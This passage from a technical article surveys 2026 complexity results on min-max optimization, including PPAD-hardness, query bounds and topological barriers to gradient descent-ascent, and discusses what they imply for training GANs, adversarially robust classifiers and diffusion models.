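If a node's signal s is 0 at an equilibrium, the field F drops out, so x and y nearly coincide in every copy except at most two, where the noise cancels almost exactly. Those two contribute at most m each, so the total stays below 3m and the node correctly has the value 0.

Suppose s is 1. If xᵢ and yᵢ are very close in some copy with a good guess, nothing in that copy is strong enough to offset F, so xᵢ must be an approximate solution of the variational inequality. If no such copy exists, every copy with a good guess has a noticeable gap between xᵢ and yᵢ. There are enough of these copies to bring the total above 3m + 1, so the node correctly has the value 1.

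So either some xᵢ solves the variational inequality, or the distances give a solution to PureCircuit. Since Bernasconi and Castiglioni derive both problems from the same End-of-A-Line instance, either solution gives an end of the line. The min-max problem is therefore PPAD-hard on the plain cube, with 1/ε, G and L polynomial in d. The 2021 paper had already shown that the problem is in PPAD.

The gadget must vanish when x = y to keep the noise small, and Brouwer's theorem implies that any such gadget has an equilibrium with x = y, where the circuit can fail. These failures can't be removed, but they can be made as hard to find as a solution of the circuit.

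*The Complexity of Gradient Descent* hides unwanted solutions in a similar way. In that paper, a solution gives an answer to either a PPAD-hard problem or a PLS-hard one, which proves only CLS-hardness. In the 2026 proof, both problems are PPAD-hard, so the proof establishes PPAD-hardness.

Even for the smallest circuit, the construction uses more than 2⁶⁴ copies (about 2 × 10¹⁹) for each node, and ε is below 10⁻⁴². These quantities are polynomial in the input size, which is all the theorem requires. Bernasconi and Castiglioni left open whether the problem stays hard when ε, G and L are constants and only the dimension grows.

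### Exponentially many queries

The February proof gives no query lower bound, because an algorithm for PureCircuit sees the entire circuit and has nothing to query. In May 2026, Bernasconi and colleagues added a third kind of gate, which computes a hidden function of its inputs. Its output has to be correct only when all its inputs are 0 or 1, so the circuit stays as tolerant as before.

The hidden function contains the colours of a StrongSperner grid, for which exponential query bounds were already known. Finding a valid assignment for a circuit with V nodes therefore takes exponentially many queries in the cube root of V. For a million nodes, the exponent is of order 100. The proof also replaces the linear variational inequality, which can be solved with few queries, with a smooth version of Brouwer's problem.

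The result answers Diakonikolas's question. Under product constraints, any algorithm that uses only function values and gradients needs at least 2^(d^c) queries for some constant c > 0, even when ε shrinks only polynomially in d. The exponent d^c may be well below d.

### Quadratic objectives

In June 2026, two groups independently showed that the hardness does not come from the complicated circuits or hidden tables used to define the functions in these proofs. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) proved PPAD-hardness on the cube for quadratic polynomials in which no variable is squared and each variable occurs in at most three terms, in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*. The degree can't be lower, since linear objectives are easy.

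*The Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) extended the hardness result to quadratic objectives by studying games between two teams, whose members share a payoff but choose their actions separately. The problem is PPAD-complete for two players against two. Against a single opponent it is only CLS-complete, and that result holds only at very high accuracy. The paper calls the February theorem a "breakthrough" and builds on its reduction.

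Both groups first wrote the construction as a cubic polynomial and then had to remove the cubic terms. No simple translation can be exact, because some cubic problems have only irrational solutions, while a quadratic problem always has a rational one. Anagnostides and colleagues approximate x³ by its tangents. On [0, 1] the curve is never below its tangents, so the highest tangent at x is the closest to the curve. They add variables to select a tangent. Each tangent is linear in x, so multiplying it by one of these variables gives a quadratic term. If the tangents touch the curve at points 0.01 apart, the slope of the selected tangent differs from the curve's by at most about 0.03. The approximation is accurate enough for proofs that allow polynomially small errors, but not for those that need exponentially small ones.

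### One variable per player

All these results require many variables. In October 2026, Kalavasis and colleagues, including Skoulakis and Zampetakis, studied the smallest case, in which x and y are single numbers between 0 and 1. Exhaustive search then takes time polynomial in 1/ε, so the question is whether an algorithm can run in time polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy.

If either player has two variables, CLS-hardness follows from the hardness of gradient descent, because f need not depend on the other player's variables. With one variable each, this argument leaves only a one-dimensional minimization, which is easy. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore reduced from a version of End-of-A-Line in which a score rises along every path. They drew the paths on a grid so that they run only right and up, and made f decrease along them. GDA gets stuck only at path ends that are solutions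 to the original problem.

Much of this follows the earlier proof for gradient descent, since a point inside the square is a fixed point of both methods exactly when the gradient is zero. The boundary needed a new analysis because the two methods can have different fixed points there. For f = y, descent stops at y = 0, while GDA stops at y = 1.

Kalavasis and colleagues also proved that every deterministic algorithm needs on the order of 1/√ε queries. This bound grows tenfold each time ε shrinks by a factor of 100, and is about 10¹⁰ at ε = 10⁻²⁰. It does not cover randomized algorithms.

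It is not known whether this problem is CLS-complete, PPAD-complete or something in between. If it is in PLS, some score improves at each step toward a solution, and the problem is no harder than gradient descent at high accuracy. If it is PPAD-complete, no such score exists unless PPAD is contained in PLS. The question can't be settled with the October construction, because its paths have a built-in score. CLS-hardness is also weaker evidence of difficulty than PPAD-hardness, since a fast algorithm for CLS would not necessarily give one for the rest of PPAD.

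### A topological obstacle

The most recent result concerns the shape of the set of equilibria. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, posted in November 2026) constructs a quadratic game with three variables per player on a cube. The game's exact GDA fixed points form a closed loop of six edges, plus one isolated point.

They proved that no continuous, deterministic update rule can leave all these points in place and also draw every starting point towards the set in a stable way. Suppose one did. Inside the cube, the loop can shrink continuously to a point. Applying the rule many times to every stage of this shrinking would move all the stages into a thin tube around the loop, without moving the loop. The loop would then shrink to a point inside the tube, which is impossible.

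The argument covers GDA and many variants with momentum or memory, regardless of their computing power, and it still holds if the game changes slightly. It does not apply to randomized or discontinuous methods, or to those that converge only to selected equilibria. It also does not imply that an equilibrium is hard to find, because the game has only six variables and exhaustive search finds an approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in 1/ε.

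## What the theorem means for GANs and adversarial training

Gradient descent usually works well for training a single neural network, even though the loss is not convex. Training two networks against each other has been much less reliable. In talks since 2021, Daskalakis has presented the theorem as an explanation of this difference.

### Daskalakis's reading

In the abstract of his 2021 keynote at the learning theory conference ALT, *Equilibrium Computation and the Foundations of Deep Learning*, Daskalakis attributed much of the progress in deep learning to gradient descent's success at finding local optima. When several networks have different objectives, he wrote, the task is to compute an equilibrium instead. In slides for a 2023 Harvard talk, *How to train deep neural nets to be strategic*, he called gradient descent against gradient descent "cyclic or chaotic" and asked whether this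 was because the problem is intractable or because the method is wrong. He used the 2021 theorem to argue that the problem is intractable, because the theorem covers every update rule.

Daskalakis also drew a wider conclusion, which he labelled "my opinion, debatable". In an earlier set of slides, *Equilibrium Computation and Machine Learning*, he wrote that researchers "cannot base multi-agent deep learning on" the recipe that had worked for single networks, roughly gradient descent plus large models, data and hardware. In 2023 he wrote more cautiously that it was "not clear how to extend" the recipe. He expected progress to come from studying each problem more closely, and his examples were AlphaGo, which combines neural networks with a tree search, and the poker program Libratus, which uses an algorithm from game theory. According to Bhatia and Rashtchian in *ALT Highlights*, a write-up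 of his keynote, he considers the theorem good news because it leaves interesting work for several fields.

Libratus's success at poker does not test the theorem, however, because poker is outside the hard class. In *Game Theory & Machine Learning*, Daskalakis notes that games of this type become concave after a change of variables that a computer can do quickly.

Daskalakis gave his audiences little sign that the 2021 proof depends on joint constraints. He did not mention them in the abstract of his keynote or of *Non-Concave Games* (2022), an essay on which equilibria exist in such games and whether they are tractable. Bhatia and Rashtchian mention them only in connection with an older theorem on the existence of equilibria. In his 2023 slides, Daskalakis allowed "global constraints" in a note beside the definitions but did not say that the hardness result needed them. His statements were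 correct, because the class of games he described includes those with joint constraints. But GANs were his main example, so a listener could easily have concluded that the theorem covered them. Daskalakis and colleagues are clearer in the 2021 paper, where they explain that the constraints appear because the proof has to couple the two players' strategies.

### The players and their constraints

In a Wasserstein GAN, a common variant, the discriminator gives each image a score, and the objective is

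f(x, y) = (average score of real images) − (average score of generated images).

The discriminator is trained to raise f and the generator to lower it. Developers may restrict the weights to a fixed range, but neither network's weights limit the values the other's can take, so the constraint set is a product of two sets, one for each network.

In adversarial training, f is the classifier's average loss on the distorted images. Typically, the attacker may change each pixel's brightness by at most 8 levels out of 255. This limit doesn't depend on the classifier's weights, so the constraint set is again a product.

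Daskalakis's explanation therefore had no supporting theorem for either application until the 2026 result. The 2021 theorem supported only his broader claim that min-max problems as a class, including those with joint constraints, are much harder than minimization. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* also lists alignment among the applications of min-max optimization, and Bernasconi and colleagues list large language models.

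### Whether training needs a local equilibrium

GAN developers want good images, and a local equilibrium does not guarantee them. Suppose every unit in one layer of the discriminator outputs zero for all images, and would still do so after a small change to the weights. The discriminator then gives every image the same score, and f stays at 0 under any small change to either network. The generator and discriminator are therefore at a local equilibrium, even if the generator produces only noise. A developer can also stop training at a pair that is not an equilibrium, as long as the images are good.

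In adversarial training, the developer wants weights that keep the loss low against the worst allowed distortion, which the attacker picks after seeing the weights. In an equilibrium, by contrast, each player's choice is a best reply to the other's. In the (x − y)² game, the minimizer gets the best guarantee by choosing x = 0.5, which keeps f at or below 0.25, but the game has no global equilibrium.

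A local equilibrium can also be a poor defence, because it limits only what the attacker can gain from short moves. With the earlier tolerances ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.09, the point (0.1, 0.1) is a local equilibrium of the same game, but the maximizer can raise f from 0 to 0.81 by moving to y = 1. Finding the worst distortion is NP-hard for a general objective even when the weights are fixed, so some of the difficulty of adversarial training does not come from competition between two learners.

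If the allowed distortions are small enough, the loss may be almost linear in them. The problem is then close to the nonconvex-concave case, which is tractable here because neither player's constraints depend on the other's choice.

### What a worst-case result leaves open

If PPAD differs from P, every efficient algorithm fails on some objectives, but the theorem does not imply that those objectives resemble the ones that arise in training. The hard objectives from February 2026 require an accuracy below 10⁻⁴², whereas networks usually train with numbers of about seven significant digits or fewer.

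A proof that GAN training itself is hard would have to encode a hard problem in the images and the architecture, and none of these proofs does that. The June 2026 results come somewhat closer because they concern quadratic polynomials, which are far simpler than a network's loss, but the coefficients still encode a specially chosen problem. Even a proof for GANs would concern the worst dataset and architecture, and developers can change an architecture or a loss that trains badly.

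Bernasconi and Castiglioni go further in their February 2026 paper. They describe the well-known frustration of training GANs and adversarial systems, and write that they prove "a more fundamental reason for this failure". Their theorem explains why nobody has found a method that works for all objectives, but it can't explain why a particular training run failed, because a poor method can also fail on an easy problem.

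### Oscillation in a GAN with four parameters

Daskalakis, Ilyas, Syrgkanis and Zeng gave an example of such a failure in 2018. The real data are points in the plane from a normal distribution centred at (3, 4). The generator adds a vector θ to random noise centred at the origin, and the discriminator scores a point by its inner product with a vector w. With unlimited samples, the noise averages out and the objective is

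f(θ, w) = w·((3, 4) − θ).

The only equilibrium is θ = (3, 4) and w = 0. The objective is linear in each player's variables, so the problem is easy. But GDA with step size η multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²) in every round. For η = 0.1, the distance grows by only 0.5% per round, but after 1,000 rounds it is about 145 times as large.

Daskalakis attributes this oscillation to the training method, not to intractability. A method called optimistic GDA removes it by taking back half of the previous step:

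x₍ₜ₊₁₎ = x₍ₜ₎ − η∇ₓf(x₍ₜ₎, y₍ₜ₎) + (η/2)∇ₓf(x₍ₜ₋₁₎, y₍ₜ₋₁₎),

and likewise for y with the signs reversed. For convex-concave objectives and small enough steps, this converges to an equilibrium. The four researchers also applied the correction to Adam, a standard optimizer, and trained a GAN on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They used the same settings for both versions, taken from earlier work on ordinary Adam. Daskalakis presents the comparison as evidence that the correction also helps when the objective is not convex-concave.

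The pictures of cycling GANs in Daskalakis's talks are therefore compatible with his explanation, but equally compatible with a bad choice of method.

### A stable GAN

In 2020, Daskalakis and colleagues called practical experience with min-max training "rife with frustration". In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025), Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues dispute that GANs have to be difficult to train. Their model, R3GAN, changes the objective in two ways. The discriminator compares each generated image with a real one instead of scoring them separately, as in a conventional GAN. It is also penalized if its score changes steeply when a real or generated image changes slightly. Once the generated images match the real ones, a flat score does not push the generator away from that solution.

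Huang and colleagues proved that training with either penalty converges if it starts near the ideal equilibrium and takes small enough steps, and that training without a penalty can fail to converge. They tested the objectives on StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image. With only the penalty on real images, training diverged early, whether the discriminator compared pairs or scored images separately. With both penalties, training was stable, and the generator produced all 1,000 kinds of image when the discriminator compared pairs but only 693 when it scored images separately.

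The runs that diverged show that a proof of local convergence guarantees little in practice. One penalty is enough for the proof, but a network with random initial weights usually starts far from the equilibrium. The run with 693 kinds of image was stable but unsatisfactory. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the conventional objective has exponentially many bad local minima, in which the generator leaves out part of the data.

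On FFHQ, a dataset of faces, R3GAN reached a Fréchet inception distance of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for the older StyleGAN2 at similar network size. This distance measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. It does not measure how much the generator or discriminator could still gain from a small change to its parameters, so it does not show whether R3GAN is near a local equilibrium.

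R3GAN does not contradict the theorem, because only an efficient method for all objectives could do that. Huang and colleagues analysed this particular game and redesigned its objective until gradient training worked on a handful of datasets. Their result weakens the empirical half of Daskalakis's argument, that gradient descent struggles when networks compete, but it required the kind of work he said would be necessary.

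### Adversarial losses in diffusion models

Most image generators today are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many steps. Each step takes time, so developers now often add a stage of adversarial training that teaches the model to produce its output in one step or a few. *One-Forcing* (2026) traces this approach from images in 2024 to text-to-video models and real-time video streaming in 2025. *Stable Audio 3* (2026) applies it to sound. Its earlier training stages use a squared-error loss, which favours averaged, overly smooth outputs, and the discriminator helps the model recover the missing detail. *ROAD* (2026) extends purely adversarial training to large one-step text-to-image models.

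*Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026) isolates the effect of the adversarial loss by training each of two finished diffusion models further with and without it, from the same starting weights, on the same data and for the same length of time. Both models did better on most measures with the adversarial loss than without it.

One advantage these systems have over the general problem is that their generator has already learned to produce good outputs, so adversarial training begins much closer to a useful solution than it would from random weights. Training may therefore need only the kind of local convergence that Huang and colleagues proved for their own objective.

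Some methods also restrict what the generator and discriminator can learn. In *ImageRAGTurbo* (2026), the discriminator is a frozen part of the original diffusion model with a few trainable layers on top, and the generator trains only a small added module. If the discriminator had only one trainable layer and it were linear, the usual objectives would be concave in its weights, and the problem would belong to the tractable nonconvex-concave class. With several trainable layers, concavity is no longer guaranteed, but the discriminator's maximization problem is still much smaller than in an ordinary GAN.

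The two networks' objectives also need not be exact opposites. In *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion*, the generator keeps its original diffusion loss and adds the adversarial one, so part of its task remains ordinary minimization. Games with partly shared interests are no easier in general, since they include min-max problems as a special case. Here, though, the diffusion loss gives the generator a target that does not depend on the discriminator.

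Training still needs care. *ImageRAGTurbo* limits how steep the discriminator's trainable layers can be, and *ROAD* found that its discriminator trained markedly worse without stabilizing measures. These results are evidence that adversarial training can work in carefully chosen conditions, but they don't change the theorem's worst-case result.

Evidence from adversarial training of classifiers has a similar limit. Researchers usually measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Training can achieve high robust accuracy without finding an equilibrium, and robust accuracy can be low for reasons unrelated to PPAD, such as too little data, too small a network or a weak attack during training.

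### How algorithm designers responded

One response was to look for conditions that exclude the hard cases. Jelena Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Michael Jordan published a guarantee of this kind in 2021. Let −F(z) be the direction in which GDA moves a pair z = (x, y). They assume that there is a solution z\* such that, at every point z,

F(z)·(z − z\*) ≥ −(ρ/2)‖F(z)‖²

for a small number ρ. If ρ is 0, the direction of GDA never points away from z\*, though it may circle around it. A positive ρ allows it to point away slightly. The GAN with four parameters satisfies the condition with ρ = 0, because the left side is always exactly 0.

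GDA can still spiral outward under this condition, so they use a version of the extragradient method. It takes a trial step, computes the gradient at the new point, and applies that gradient from the original point. When x and y are unconstrained, the method reaches a point where F has length at most ε in O(1/ε²) steps. The condition is hard to check for a neural network because it refers to an unknown solution and to every point z.

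In 2023, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, with Noah Golowich, introduced STay-ON-the-Ridge, a method that converges to a local equilibrium without such a condition but has no polynomial bound on its running time. It is based on colouring a grid as in the 2021 proof, with GDA as the map. The proof of Sperner's lemma traces a path through such a grid to a cell with the right colours. As the grid becomes finer, the path approaches a curve, which the method follows using second derivatives of f. The curve can be extremely long, like the paths in End-of-A-Line. Daskalakis has suggested simplifying the method so that it needs only gradients, and looking for games in which it is fast.

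A third option is to accept a weaker solution. In *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games*, Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) look for a list of pairs (x, y) instead of a single pair. The list is a Φ-equilibrium if neither player would gain on average by applying the same change, taken from an allowed set Φ, to its choice in every pair. They give an efficient learning algorithm for finite Φ. If Φ contains infinitely many small changes, ordinary gradient descent works in some cases.

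The earlier example (x − 0.5)(y − 0.5) shows how much weaker this notion of a solution is. The slopes in x and the slopes in y each average to 0 over the eight points of GDA's cycle. Neither player can gain on average by shifting all its choices by the same small amount, so the cycle that counted as a failure of GDA is now a solution. For a GAN, the corresponding solution would be a collection of generators and discriminators, and any single generator in it might produce poor images.
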